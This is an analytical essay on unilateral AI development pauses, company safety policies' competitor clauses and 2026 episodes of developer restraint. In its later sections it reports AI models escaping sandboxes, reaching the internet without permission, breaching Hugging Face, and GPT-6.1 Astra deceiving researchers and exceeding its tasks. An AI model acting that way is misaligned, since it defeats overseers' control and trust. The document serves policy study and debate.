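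If only two rivals followed, the risk would be somewhere between 5% and 25%. The chance that rivals follow also depends on why the developer stops. In the indefinite-stop scenario, the British government's AI Security Institute and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, review Anthropic's evidence of misalignment. Anthropic then presents it to the other companies, which have privately seen similar signs in their own models. Rivals would find that evidence far harder to dismiss than a statement of principle.

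Rivals might dismiss a weaker case for stopping if they distrust whoever makes it. Decker (2026) argues in *Three Points About AI Safety* that companies will treat warnings as a ploy if they come from people who would oppose AI whatever happened, much as an army distrusts an enemy who asks for a ceasefire while losing. Decker is criticising campaigners and their demand that decent people refuse to work for AI companies. A developer that gives up revenue to stop is less open to this suspicion, although its rivals may still wonder whether it had fallen behind or run short of computers.

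Decker agrees with Alexander about the risk if nobody follows. Caution costs money, because a company has to pay for more monitoring or delay a release when something looks wrong. It can afford this only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leading companies paused, the trailing ones would catch up, and closer competition would push everyone towards riskier strategies. On this view, a pause does harm even after it ends, and 21% is too low.

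A participant in the discussion of Anthropic's pause doubts that it matters who leads. The participant argues that if a sufficiently capable AI can solve alignment, whichever developer leads will use it for that, since no developer wants to lose control of its own system, and that if alignment is extremely hard, even a careful company will fail. This argument holds at both extremes but omits the cases in between, where alignment can be solved, but only by a developer that spends months on it or gives up a release. Alexander's argument depends on these intermediate cases. If they are rare, continuing is nearly as risky as stopping alone, and even a small chance that others will follow is enough to justify stopping. In the economist Gan's model of three equally careful companies, one company's halt lowers the risk even if the other two carry on as before.

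The 20% for continuing raises the question of timing. Decker sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least three years, partly because a hostile AI would need robots that don't yet exist to keep itself running, and partly because each new model has taken far more computing power than the last, which makes a sudden leap unlikely. He therefore thinks it is too early to use up the lead on a pause, and compares pausing now with OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back GPT-2, a model that looks harmless today. The AI company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent of it. Mowshowitz writes in his commentary on the employees' open letter that, until the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, he too would have called a forced slowdown premature. He would instead have asked the companies to move resources into safety.

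Waiting is a good plan only if the developer can recognise the right moment to stop and still has a lead when it comes. Decker argues that nobody will ever know that alignment has been solved, because people would have to rely on AI systems to check other AI systems and could never rule out that they were all scheming together. Decker uses this to argue against a pause, since the condition for ending it would never be met. But it also weakens the case for waiting, because a developer that can't tell whether its system is safe may also fail to notice when it has become dangerous.

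### The price of a pause that everyone joins

The remaining number, 5% if the others follow, leaves out what wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, considers the largest downside of a pause. AI progress depends on steadily better chips and a huge rise in investment, and investment depends on momentum. A pause would probably break that momentum and bring on an "AI winter", a long period with little money or interest, after which the world might never build superintelligence. wolajacy considers that worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Someone who thought a mutual pause was certain to become permanent, and a permanent halt as bad as a 15% chance of disaster, would have to raise the 5% to 20%. Stopping would then be unjustified however likely the others were to follow.

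Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the fear of never restarting is badly out of proportion. She argues that if superintelligence is so valuable, people are unlikely to forget about it, and she compares refusing to stop because of this fear to being on fire and refusing to be put out in case one is never warm again. She thinks stopping too little would be far worse than stopping too much. wolajacy's point about investment has some force against a halt of many years but much less against a pause of a few months, especially since companies could keep selling the AI they already have, as the supporter in Alexander's dialogue notes.

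Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, takes the costs of restraint seriously but still favours being able to use it. His March 2026 essay says that safe development depends on three things: progress in safety research, the ability to judge risks, and "capability restraint", the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. Many opponents of restraint admit that there are realistic scenarios in which AI kills or disempowers humanity unless its development is slowed. Carlsmith says their position amounts to "our plan is to die" in those scenarios.

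Carlsmith's essay distinguishes individual restraint, such as dropping out of the race or using up a lead, from restraint by several parties together. A developer can act alone without anyone's agreement, but this does little to restrain its rivals. Collective restraint could limit them too, but it carries larger dangers. It might concentrate power in whoever runs the scheme, give authoritarian governments an advantage, or provoke a backlash that leaves AI no safer. It might also create an "overhang", in which progress builds up during the halt and then arrives faster than society can adapt. Carlsmith proposes "building the brakes" first, so that governments and companies can stop if stronger evidence of danger appears.

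That is far from SURA, and it leaves a gap that a single developer could fill. Mechanisms to restrain every developer will take time to build, and until they exist, each company can restrain only itself.

### Is it wrong to build it whatever rivals do?

These numbers don't matter to someone who thinks a developer must not build something that may kill everyone. That rule requires the developer to stop even in the starting example with a 10% chance of being followed, where stopping raises the risk from 20% to 23%. Defenders of the rule can say that a company is responsible for what it builds, and that its rivals are responsible for what they do after it stops. Critics can say that the extra three percentage points of risk fall on billions of people who care very little whose fault it is. Better forecasts won't settle this disagreement, since both sides could accept the same ones.

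Mowshowitz holds a softer version. He isn't a deontologist (someone who thinks some acts are wrong whatever their results), but he thinks building such a thing would be evil by a deontologist's standards. His own view is that a developer should stop unless there is a good enough reason not to. In practice the decision again depends on consequences, but a developer that can't estimate its numbers has to stop, whereas Alexander would have it continue.

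Alexander uses analogies to defend a developer that continues when its rivals will not stop. He thinks war is evil, but he wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender or good people to desert its army. He would like every country to give up its nuclear weapons, but wouldn't ask one to disarm while its enemies stay armed. He thinks American party politics is vicious, but still supports the Democrats as the lesser evil. He argues that someone who has tried hard for a fair bargain and failed needn't then press the better side to give up.

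The analogies leave out that an AI developer's system may be dangerous as soon as it works. Ukraine's army, by contrast, is not at risk of destroying Ukraine and everyone else by mistake, and a country can keep nuclear weapons for decades as a deterrent without firing them. Pace offers replacement analogies that include this danger. In one, firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would cause human extinction. One country is secretly building enough of them to seize power by threatening extinction. A second country responds by racing to seize power first in the same way and then disempower its rival. Pace asks whether anyone who foiled the first country should then reward the second.

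Pace's examples are also biased, because most of them put the reader in the place of a government or an onlooker who can condemn both racers. A strong government could stop both, but a company deciding whether to halt cannot stop its rivals. Pace's last example is closer to the company's situation. In it, an employee's AI safety company starts building a doomsday device on the grounds that its people are more upstanding than the competitor's and slightly smarter about safety. But a doomsday device is designed to kill. If the company's product had a 20% chance of causing a disaster and the competitor's had a 25% chance, the employee's choice would be harder, and Alexander's lesser evil would be real.

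Buterin's moral objection doesn't depend on the odds. Drawing on Alexander's own older essays, he asks people to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. In those essays, Alexander prefers weapons that work better for people who are right, such as logical argument, to weapons that work equally well for anyone. Racing to build powerful AI works equally well for anyone. Each developer can believe it is the careful one, and if they all follow the rule "race if you are more careful than the rest", they all race. Alexander could fairly answer that some developers really are more careful, and that a rule which ignores this discards useful information. But developers are poor judges of their own carefulness, since each has a large financial stake in the answer. Plan C would be easier to defend if someone other than the companies decided which of them were careful enough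 to stay in the race.

The argument from consequences favors the limited unilateral pause, but the pause fails the strict moral rule because a company that resumes after three months is building the dangerous thing again. The same is true of Lifland's proposal that the United States should resume slowly if talks with China fail. Amodei's position allows an open-ended stop, at least on paper. In a passage that Lifland quotes, he writes that he believes AI can be built safely, and that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". He does not mention rivals there, but he does leave Anthropic to decide when its own belief has changed.

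## What do company safety policies say about competitors?

Amodei made his promise to stop in an essay, but Anthropic's formal commitments are in its Responsible Scaling Policy. How much restraint they require depends partly on what competitors do. Other companies have similar policies. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in London, counted 13 organisations that had published one by October 2025.

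A typical policy sets capability thresholds, such as the ability to help people with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, and describes the safeguards a model needs once it crosses one. The company writes the policy and can change it. At least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) have also taken competitors' models into account in their policies. Some clauses loosen a company's duties when rivals are careless, and others tighten them when rivals are careful. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy had a clause that could loosen its duties. It now has clauses that can tighten them, but its baseline duties are less strict than before.

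### How Anthropic dropped its duty to pause

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. The company promised not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It would have to pause if a model was about to reach the next threshold and the safeguards weren't ready. The policy would have been a unilateral cap if it had contained no exceptions.

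The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was advancing so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. Anthropic widened this exception considerably in October 2024. If another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its safeguards because its own contribution to the risk would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate.

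Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and removed the duty to pause. Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem", because the risk to the world depends on several developers. If one paused while the rest continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals, such as maintaining its existing protections against weapons misuse, from what it thinks the whole industry should do, such as having security strong enough to keep well-funded attackers from stealing a model. Anthropic writes that it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

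Anthropic also writes in version 3.0 that its previous policy applied "without regard to" whether other developers did the same, which overlooks the exception in that policy. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis, Williams and Freund point out that the exception had made all of the old commitments conditional in principle. In their account, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if its rivals were careless, and now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if its rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead.

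The starting point matters most when the evidence about rivals is ambiguous, as it usually is. The old policy required a company that couldn't tell what its rivals were doing to keep its strong safeguards or pause, while the new one lets it carry on. Irving's doubts about conditional commitments therefore apply much more strongly to the new policy.

Anthropic (2026) gave three practical reasons in its announcement:

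- Its tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.
- Governments have moved slowly, and American politics has turned towards competitiveness and growth.
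- One company may be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

The last of these is a good reason not to promise a particular safeguard. It is a weaker reason to drop a pause, since a company that can't build the safeguard could still refrain from building the model. To justify dropping the pause, Anthropic needs its argument about rivals. An executive put that argument more bluntly to TIME, seeing no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

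### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He writes that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that the policy was binding. A commenter on the post recalls that Anthropic employees, in almost every conversation on the subject, described the policy as an explicit commitment and asked outsiders to hold the company to it. Both accounts can be true, because the exception was in the written policy and the employees apparently didn't mention it.

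*The MisAnthropic Statement* is harsher, accusing Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Its signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed the statement on 18 November, ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. Anthropic did weaken its pledge to pause, but "quietly" is harder to defend, since the company announced version 3.0 of its safety policy on its website and explained the change.

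Williams and Freund viewed the change rather negatively at first but became more positive. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pledge and actually pause, but fall behind. It could keep the pledge and use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the pledge openly and publish more about its risks, which they prefer. They also see a problem with the old pledge that had little to do with rivals. If crossing a threshold leads to an expensive pause, a company has a reason to deny that it has crossed it.

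Williams and Freund's preference depends on a guess that Anthropic would probably never have paused. If so, the world lost little when Anthropic dropped the pledge. But they also think a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have moved others to act, whereas a report in which a company admits to unacceptable risk but defends a release would not. So even a modest chance of a pause could have been valuable. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting, and say that Anthropic should push harder for regulation if it believes its own argument about collective action.

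### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Anthropic still listed it as the current version when it updated its policy page on 2 December. Appendix A contains the competitor clauses, which cover three scenarios:

| Scenario | What the evidence must show | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model or will imminently have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
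| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can make such an argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has done so |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | There is strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

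Anthropic itself judges the evidence on whether a scenario applies. It admits in its policy's appendix that it will often lack the information to tell and will have to use its best judgment.

A model is "highly capable" if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which a developer could reach in two ways. Its models might be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. Or AI progress might double in speed, plausibly in large part because AI was automating research, and be likely to accelerate further. Anthropic compares the new pace with both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help.

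Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding standard because yearly improvements multiply. Suppose that in a normal year, developers use three times as much compute and their algorithms become three times as efficient, a combined improvement of $3 \times 3 = 9$ times. Two such years give $9 \times 9 = 81$, so progress has doubled if a single year brings an improvement of about 81 times, rather than 18. Anthropic added in July that steady progress doesn't count, even if it would have slowed sharply without AI's help.

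Anthropic may now have reached this threshold. Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic wrote in a filing to the American financial regulator on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking they hadn't.

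The filing makes it more likely that Anthropic "will imminently develop" a highly capable model, which is half of what the leading scenario requires. Anthropic says it is still evaluating the implications, and the filing doesn't specify the models or when they will arrive.

The other half requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. This is much harder to satisfy, because the leading American companies are close together and don't release all their strongest models. The required delay also can't last longer than the lead. If Anthropic were nine months ahead and considered any lead under three months insignificant, it would have to hold back for at most about six months, even if it still couldn't show that its model was safe.

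### Three developers close together

Suppose developers A, B and C each expect to have a highly capable model within two months. A has adopted Anthropic's policy but can't yet make a strong argument that its model's risks are contained. B can make that argument for its own model. C has weak safeguards and no plans to improve them.

B and C are about to have similar models, so A isn't clearly in the lead. C lacks strong safety measures, so not all of A's competitors have them. If B has a better safeguard that A could easily copy, A must make a significant effort to do so, but it needn't delay anything in the meantime. A can therefore go ahead with a model that doesn't meet the standard it recommends for the whole industry.

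Small changes to the example can bring the duty to delay back:

| Change | Must A delay? |
|---|---|
| C adopts strong safeguards and shows that they work | Yes, until A matches B and C |
| C adopts strong safeguards but keeps them secret | No, because A lacks strong evidence |
| C falls two years behind | Yes, until A matches B |
| B and C both fall two years behind | Yes, until A can show that the risk is contained or no longer has a significant lead |

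One careless developer near the frontier is therefore enough to remove A's duty to delay. The chance that there is one rises as more developers reach the frontier. Suppose, for illustration, that each competitor independently has an 80% chance of providing strong evidence of its safety. With five competitors, the chance that all of them do so is $0.8^5$, or about 33%.

The example would probably have ended similarly under Anthropic's old policy. A would have had to pause, but it could have cited C's carelessness as a reason to lower its safeguards and continue. To do that, it would have had to invoke the exception, acknowledge the overall risk and lobby for regulation.

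Anthropic's current policy requires it to publish a risk report every three to six months. In a report, Anthropic may conclude that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justify going ahead partly by comparison with rivals. In that case, it must compare its capabilities and safeguards with theirs and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also discuss the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to govern the company. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy can approve it.

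These rules make it harder for Anthropic to use C as an excuse without anyone noticing. They don't require it to stop.

### The option of a voluntary pause

Defenders of the policy can reply that A may still stop. Anthropic writes in Appendix A that its commitments leave it free not to train or deploy models in other circumstances. It also says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where none of the three scenarios applies. Anthropic added the statement about pausing in version 3.1, in April 2026, and described that revision as mostly a clarification.

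Anthropic has since used this kind of discretion. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November so that its safety and security work could keep up. Such a pause limits who can use the strongest models, but doesn't by itself stop a company from building them or using them in its own research.

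The reply is correct, but a company could always stop, whether or not its own policy said so. A promise to "strongly consider" something also gives competitors very little to rely on. B can learn something from the duties to delay about whether A will wait while B finishes its safety work, but almost nothing from A's discretion.

### The other companies' clauses

OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework. The first version, from 2023, contained no comparison with competitors. OpenAI added one in April 2025 for cases in which another developer builds or releases a system with "high" or "critical" capability (the top two tiers in the framework) without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then adjust the safeguards it requires of itself, but only if it

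- rigorously confirms that this has happened;
- judges that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the adjustment; and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this.

The clause covers the critical tier, where OpenAI has pledged to pause. If a rival is careless, OpenAI could accept weaker controls as sufficient and end the pause sooner.

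Unlike Anthropic's old exception, the last condition limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards. If OpenAI were at 8 on a safeguard scale from 0 to 10 and a careless rival were at 2, OpenAI could drop to 3 but not to 2. If every company except the careless rival had the same rule, they could all drop to 3 but no lower, as long as the rival stayed at 2. The condition prevents companies from undercutting one another, but it allows them to give up most of their safeguards unless this would meaningfully increase the overall risk.

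Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of the safety measures in its policy might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025 but kept its argument that certain measures protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. It may also lower its recommended security for a model whose capabilities aren't meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security.

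Meta's February 2025 policy builds the comparison with other models into its risk threshold. A model reaches the critical level only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If a rival has already released a model that makes the scenario possible, Meta's equally dangerous model may never count as critical. Meta then wouldn't need an exception to its policy, whereas OpenAI has to confirm the facts and announce one. However, Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

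Microsoft and Amazon were vaguer in the policies they published the same month. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to the tools and information already available, including open-weight models. Amazon asks whether a model gives "material uplift" beyond other public research or existing tools, such as internet search. This baseline might include competitors' models, but Amazon doesn't specify.

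OpenAI made a different promise in its 2018 charter, long before companies had policies of this sort. If another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. No current competitor clause goes as far; even Anthropic promises only to match careful rivals. But the charter leaves OpenAI to decide whether a rival qualifies for its help, and a company in a close race has a strong incentive to delay that decision.

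The table sorts the clauses by what a competitor has to do to change a company's duties. Except for the charter, the wording from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon was in force in October 2025.

| Clause | What changes the company's duties | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | A rival passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Loosens |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival builds a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Loosens |
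| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Similar public models have weaker security | Loosens |
| Meta, 2025 | A rival's model already makes the catastrophe possible | Loosens, by changing what counts as critical |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Available tools, including open-weight models, already provide the capability | Loosens, by reducing the measured risk |
| Amazon, 2025 | Public research or tools already provide the capability | May loosen, if "tools" includes rivals' models |
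| Anthropic, 2026 | All rivals at the frontier are careful, or one has a better safeguard | Tightens |
| Anthropic, 2026 | No rival is close | Tightens |
| OpenAI charter, 2018 | A careful rival is close to success | Tightens, up to ceasing to compete |

The clauses that loosen duties apply if even one rival is careless or one public model is weakly protected, while the strongest of Anthropic's tightening clauses applies only if every rival at the frontier is careful or none is close. In a field with many developers, some more careful than others, the loosening clauses will therefore apply more often, even if companies interpret both kinds honestly.

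### Is it reasonable to judge risk against rivals?

Most of the clauses that let companies loosen their safety policies rely on marginal risk, which here means the risk a system adds to what rivals' systems already cause. Marginal risk is usually easier to measure than absolute (total) risk, because a company can compare two models without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. The result depends on the baseline, which might be a world without AI, the models available in 2023, the company's own previous model or a competitor's latest one. Williams and colleagues think using marginal risk is generally sensible and object mainly to using competitors as the baseline.

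The companies' reasoning has some force, because if anyone can already download a model that will help make a weapon, strict safeguards on a second, equally capable model may do little to protect the public. OpenAI argues that a careless rival limits how much its own safeguards can achieve, and Anthropic's old exception relied on a similar argument. Williams and colleagues suspect the companies also have a commercial reason, since safeguards take time and money, and a company that keeps them when its rivals don't is at a disadvantage. None of the companies gives this reason in its policy.

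Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can reliably establish any of the things this argument requires. The company must know that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own. Companies struggle to determine this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stricter protections, it still hadn't decided whether the model needed them. The company must also know that the rival's safeguards are weaker, although rivals keep some safeguards secret and others don't show in a model's behaviour. A company with a financial interest in the answer may easily overestimate the danger of the rival's model and underestimate the rival's safeguards, and both mistakes make it easier to justify lowering its own safeguards.

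Finally, the company must know that lowering its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the total risk. For deliberate misuse, this assumes that criminals know about the careless rival's model, can easily switch to it and would gain nothing by using both. The last assumption is especially doubtful, since two models with different strengths can be more useful to an attacker together than either alone. For accidents, such as bad medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people using poorly protected models, so a second careless company would add to it.

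The argument is weakest for loss of control, the danger that motivates most proposals for capability caps. If each poorly controlled model has an independent 1% chance of escaping and causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is $1 - 0.99^2$, or 1.99%, with two models and 4.9% with five. Each company could truthfully report that it had added only about one percentage point. Williams and colleagues call this gradual accumulation a "boiling frog" effect, and contrast it with a sudden race to the bottom in which one company drops its safeguards and the rest quickly follow.

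These objections are much weaker against the argument that Anthropic made in February 2026. A company can accept that its own model would add substantially to the danger and still believe that stopping would let more careless developers take the lead. GovAI's analysis of marginal risk doesn't test that belief. The belief can justify continuing to develop AI, but it doesn't justify becoming careless unless the company couldn't otherwise stay at the frontier.

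Companies in other industries can rarely use a competitor's safety record as an excuse. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline lower its safety standards because another airline had killed more passengers. Courts may also reject this kind of excuse. In their example, a worker has worked in five asbestos mines, and the exposure from any two would have been enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some countries would hold all five liable. An AI company might be in an even weaker position if it had recognised a risk, introduced a safeguard and then removed it because of a rival, since it could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable. If OpenAI used its clause, the public acknowledgement it requires could become evidence against the company.

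## Has one developer's restraint, or a promise to match rivals, led others to hold back?

There is no clear case so far of a developer holding back because a rival did or promised to match others. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work in 2026, but each gave its own systems as the reason, not a rival's actions. Several company heads have publicly agreed that the industry should slow down, but without naming a date or a training run.

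These cases differ in whether the company delayed a release or delayed development. Delaying a release keeps the model from customers, attackers and anyone who wants to distil it, but only delaying development slows the advance of frontier capabilities.

### The first Claude

Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. Google was also keeping its chatbot, LaMDA, from general release. Neither company had promised the other anything. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Google announced a competing product within ten weeks. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

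Anthropic had held back a release for about a year and so lost the chance to launch the first popular chatbot. Its restraint could hardly have influenced OpenAI, since few outsiders knew about it. If the episode shows any influence between rivals, it is that OpenAI's release ended the restraint of two other companies.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's restraint in 2026 went further because it included training. The company paused training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that on 7 August the company also paused some work on its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gives both events as reasons for strengthening its security, its monitoring of models' reasoning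 and its alignment research. GPT-6 Astra was on the market by 11 September, less than eight weeks after OpenAI disclosed the breach.

OpenAI paused again that month, delaying training of its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported in *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) that the pause also covered evaluation of those models, and that OpenAI has said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

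By 23 October, OpenAI was describing in *Securing our frontier model training environment* how it would resume. It had built offline environments for training and set its strongest models to attack them. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that OpenAI had tried to isolate. After a pause of some weeks, OpenAI therefore had a list of specific security weaknesses to fix.

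The best-known case of restraint that autumn was only a cancelled release. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI gave up a model, due in October, that it had expected to be much better at working without human help. But it had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier and two further models, Sol and Luna, the week before, so it still had new products to sell.

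### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's steps of 30 November combined three kinds of restraint: a six-week delay to pretraining, a pause in general releases and a 14-day wait. The delay will last longer if the company isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work and had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

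Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. But Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and the AI Futures Project estimates that a delay of this kind loses two to three days, which suggests that the real loss is far smaller.

Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. A one-day price change is weak evidence, especially since reports had just appeared that Anthropic would publish research on breaking encryption. Customers may be more nervous than shareholders. Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* reported that the two companies' earlier pledges to slow down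 had unsettled some startups that buy from them.

The 14-day wait drew the most scorn. Häggström had earlier compared pacing to driving in fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50, but in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) he thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure. He supposes that AI, once it is improving itself, might need six more generations to reach the most dangerous levels, in which case the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

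How much a fixed wait slows progress depends on how quickly the generations follow one another. Suppose each new model takes $L$ days to build once its predecessor is available for research, and that research stands still during a wait of $w$ days. Progress then slows by

$$\frac{w}{L+w}.$$

| Time to build each generation | 14-day wait | 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 13% slower | 40% slower |
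| 30 days | 32% slower | 67% slower |

These are upper limits, since researchers can keep using the older model while they wait. The wait is useful in that it slows development most when AI is improving itself fastest. Amodei presents it as an experiment and a small first step towards the 60 days or more that he wants the law to require.

The five cases compare as follows:

| Case | Training | Use of the new model in AI research | General release |
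|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022–23 | Continued | Continued | Delayed by about a year |
| OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Paused | Unclear | GPT-6 Astra out by 11 September |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Paused for the strongest models | Unclear | Sol and Luna came out |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Finished before the decision | Unclear | Cancelled |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Next pretraining run delayed by six weeks or more | Delayed by 14 days | Paused |

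### Did rivals respond?

For a few weeks in August, an apparent lull at the AI frontier suggested that one developer's restraint, or a promise to match rivals, might have led others to hold back. The lull was over by September. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared it to the yellow flag in a Formula One race, when every driver slows down and nobody may overtake. But he noted that the companies had no formal agreement and pointed to other possible influences, such as a White House plan to vet frontier models before wide release.

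Anthropic's delay came after OpenAI's pauses, but Amodei's account suggests that they had a common cause rather than that Anthropic was following OpenAI. In his September essay he gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face breach had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He urged every company to act as if the breach had been its own. On this account, OpenAI's accident influenced Anthropic, while its pauses may have had no effect.

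The two companies also shared other pressures. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a harsher crackdown, with elections weeks away. OpenAI was also short of computing power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company short of computing power gives up less by postponing a training run.

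Coincidence is also likely in such a busy half-year. If a leading company had an even chance of delaying something in any two-month period, whatever its rivals did, half of all delays would appear to be imitated within two months. The evidence would be much stronger if a company with no incident of its own had postponed a particular training run after a rival did, given the rival's delay as its reason, and started again when the rival did, but none of the five cases comes close to this.

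OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's November essay. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, propose shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The only pause it reports is the one from September. January will be a better test of whether rivals are holding back, because by then they will have had time to postpone something of their own.

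Amodei believes that restraint spreads through a "Race to the Top". In his November essay, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies then became much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in. He also thinks that while rivals may pick up good habits from Anthropic, its effort to stay in front induces them to race to superintelligence.

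The record fits a modest version of Amodei's view. A dozen organisations have followed Anthropic in publishing safety policies, though governments contributed to this, since many of the companies had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to write them. Anthropic also committed in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and the White House has since urged the whole industry to take similar steps. These practices are fairly cheap to copy, but a pause would lose a rival revenue and possibly its place in the race, so difficulty recruiting staff is much less likely to bring one about.

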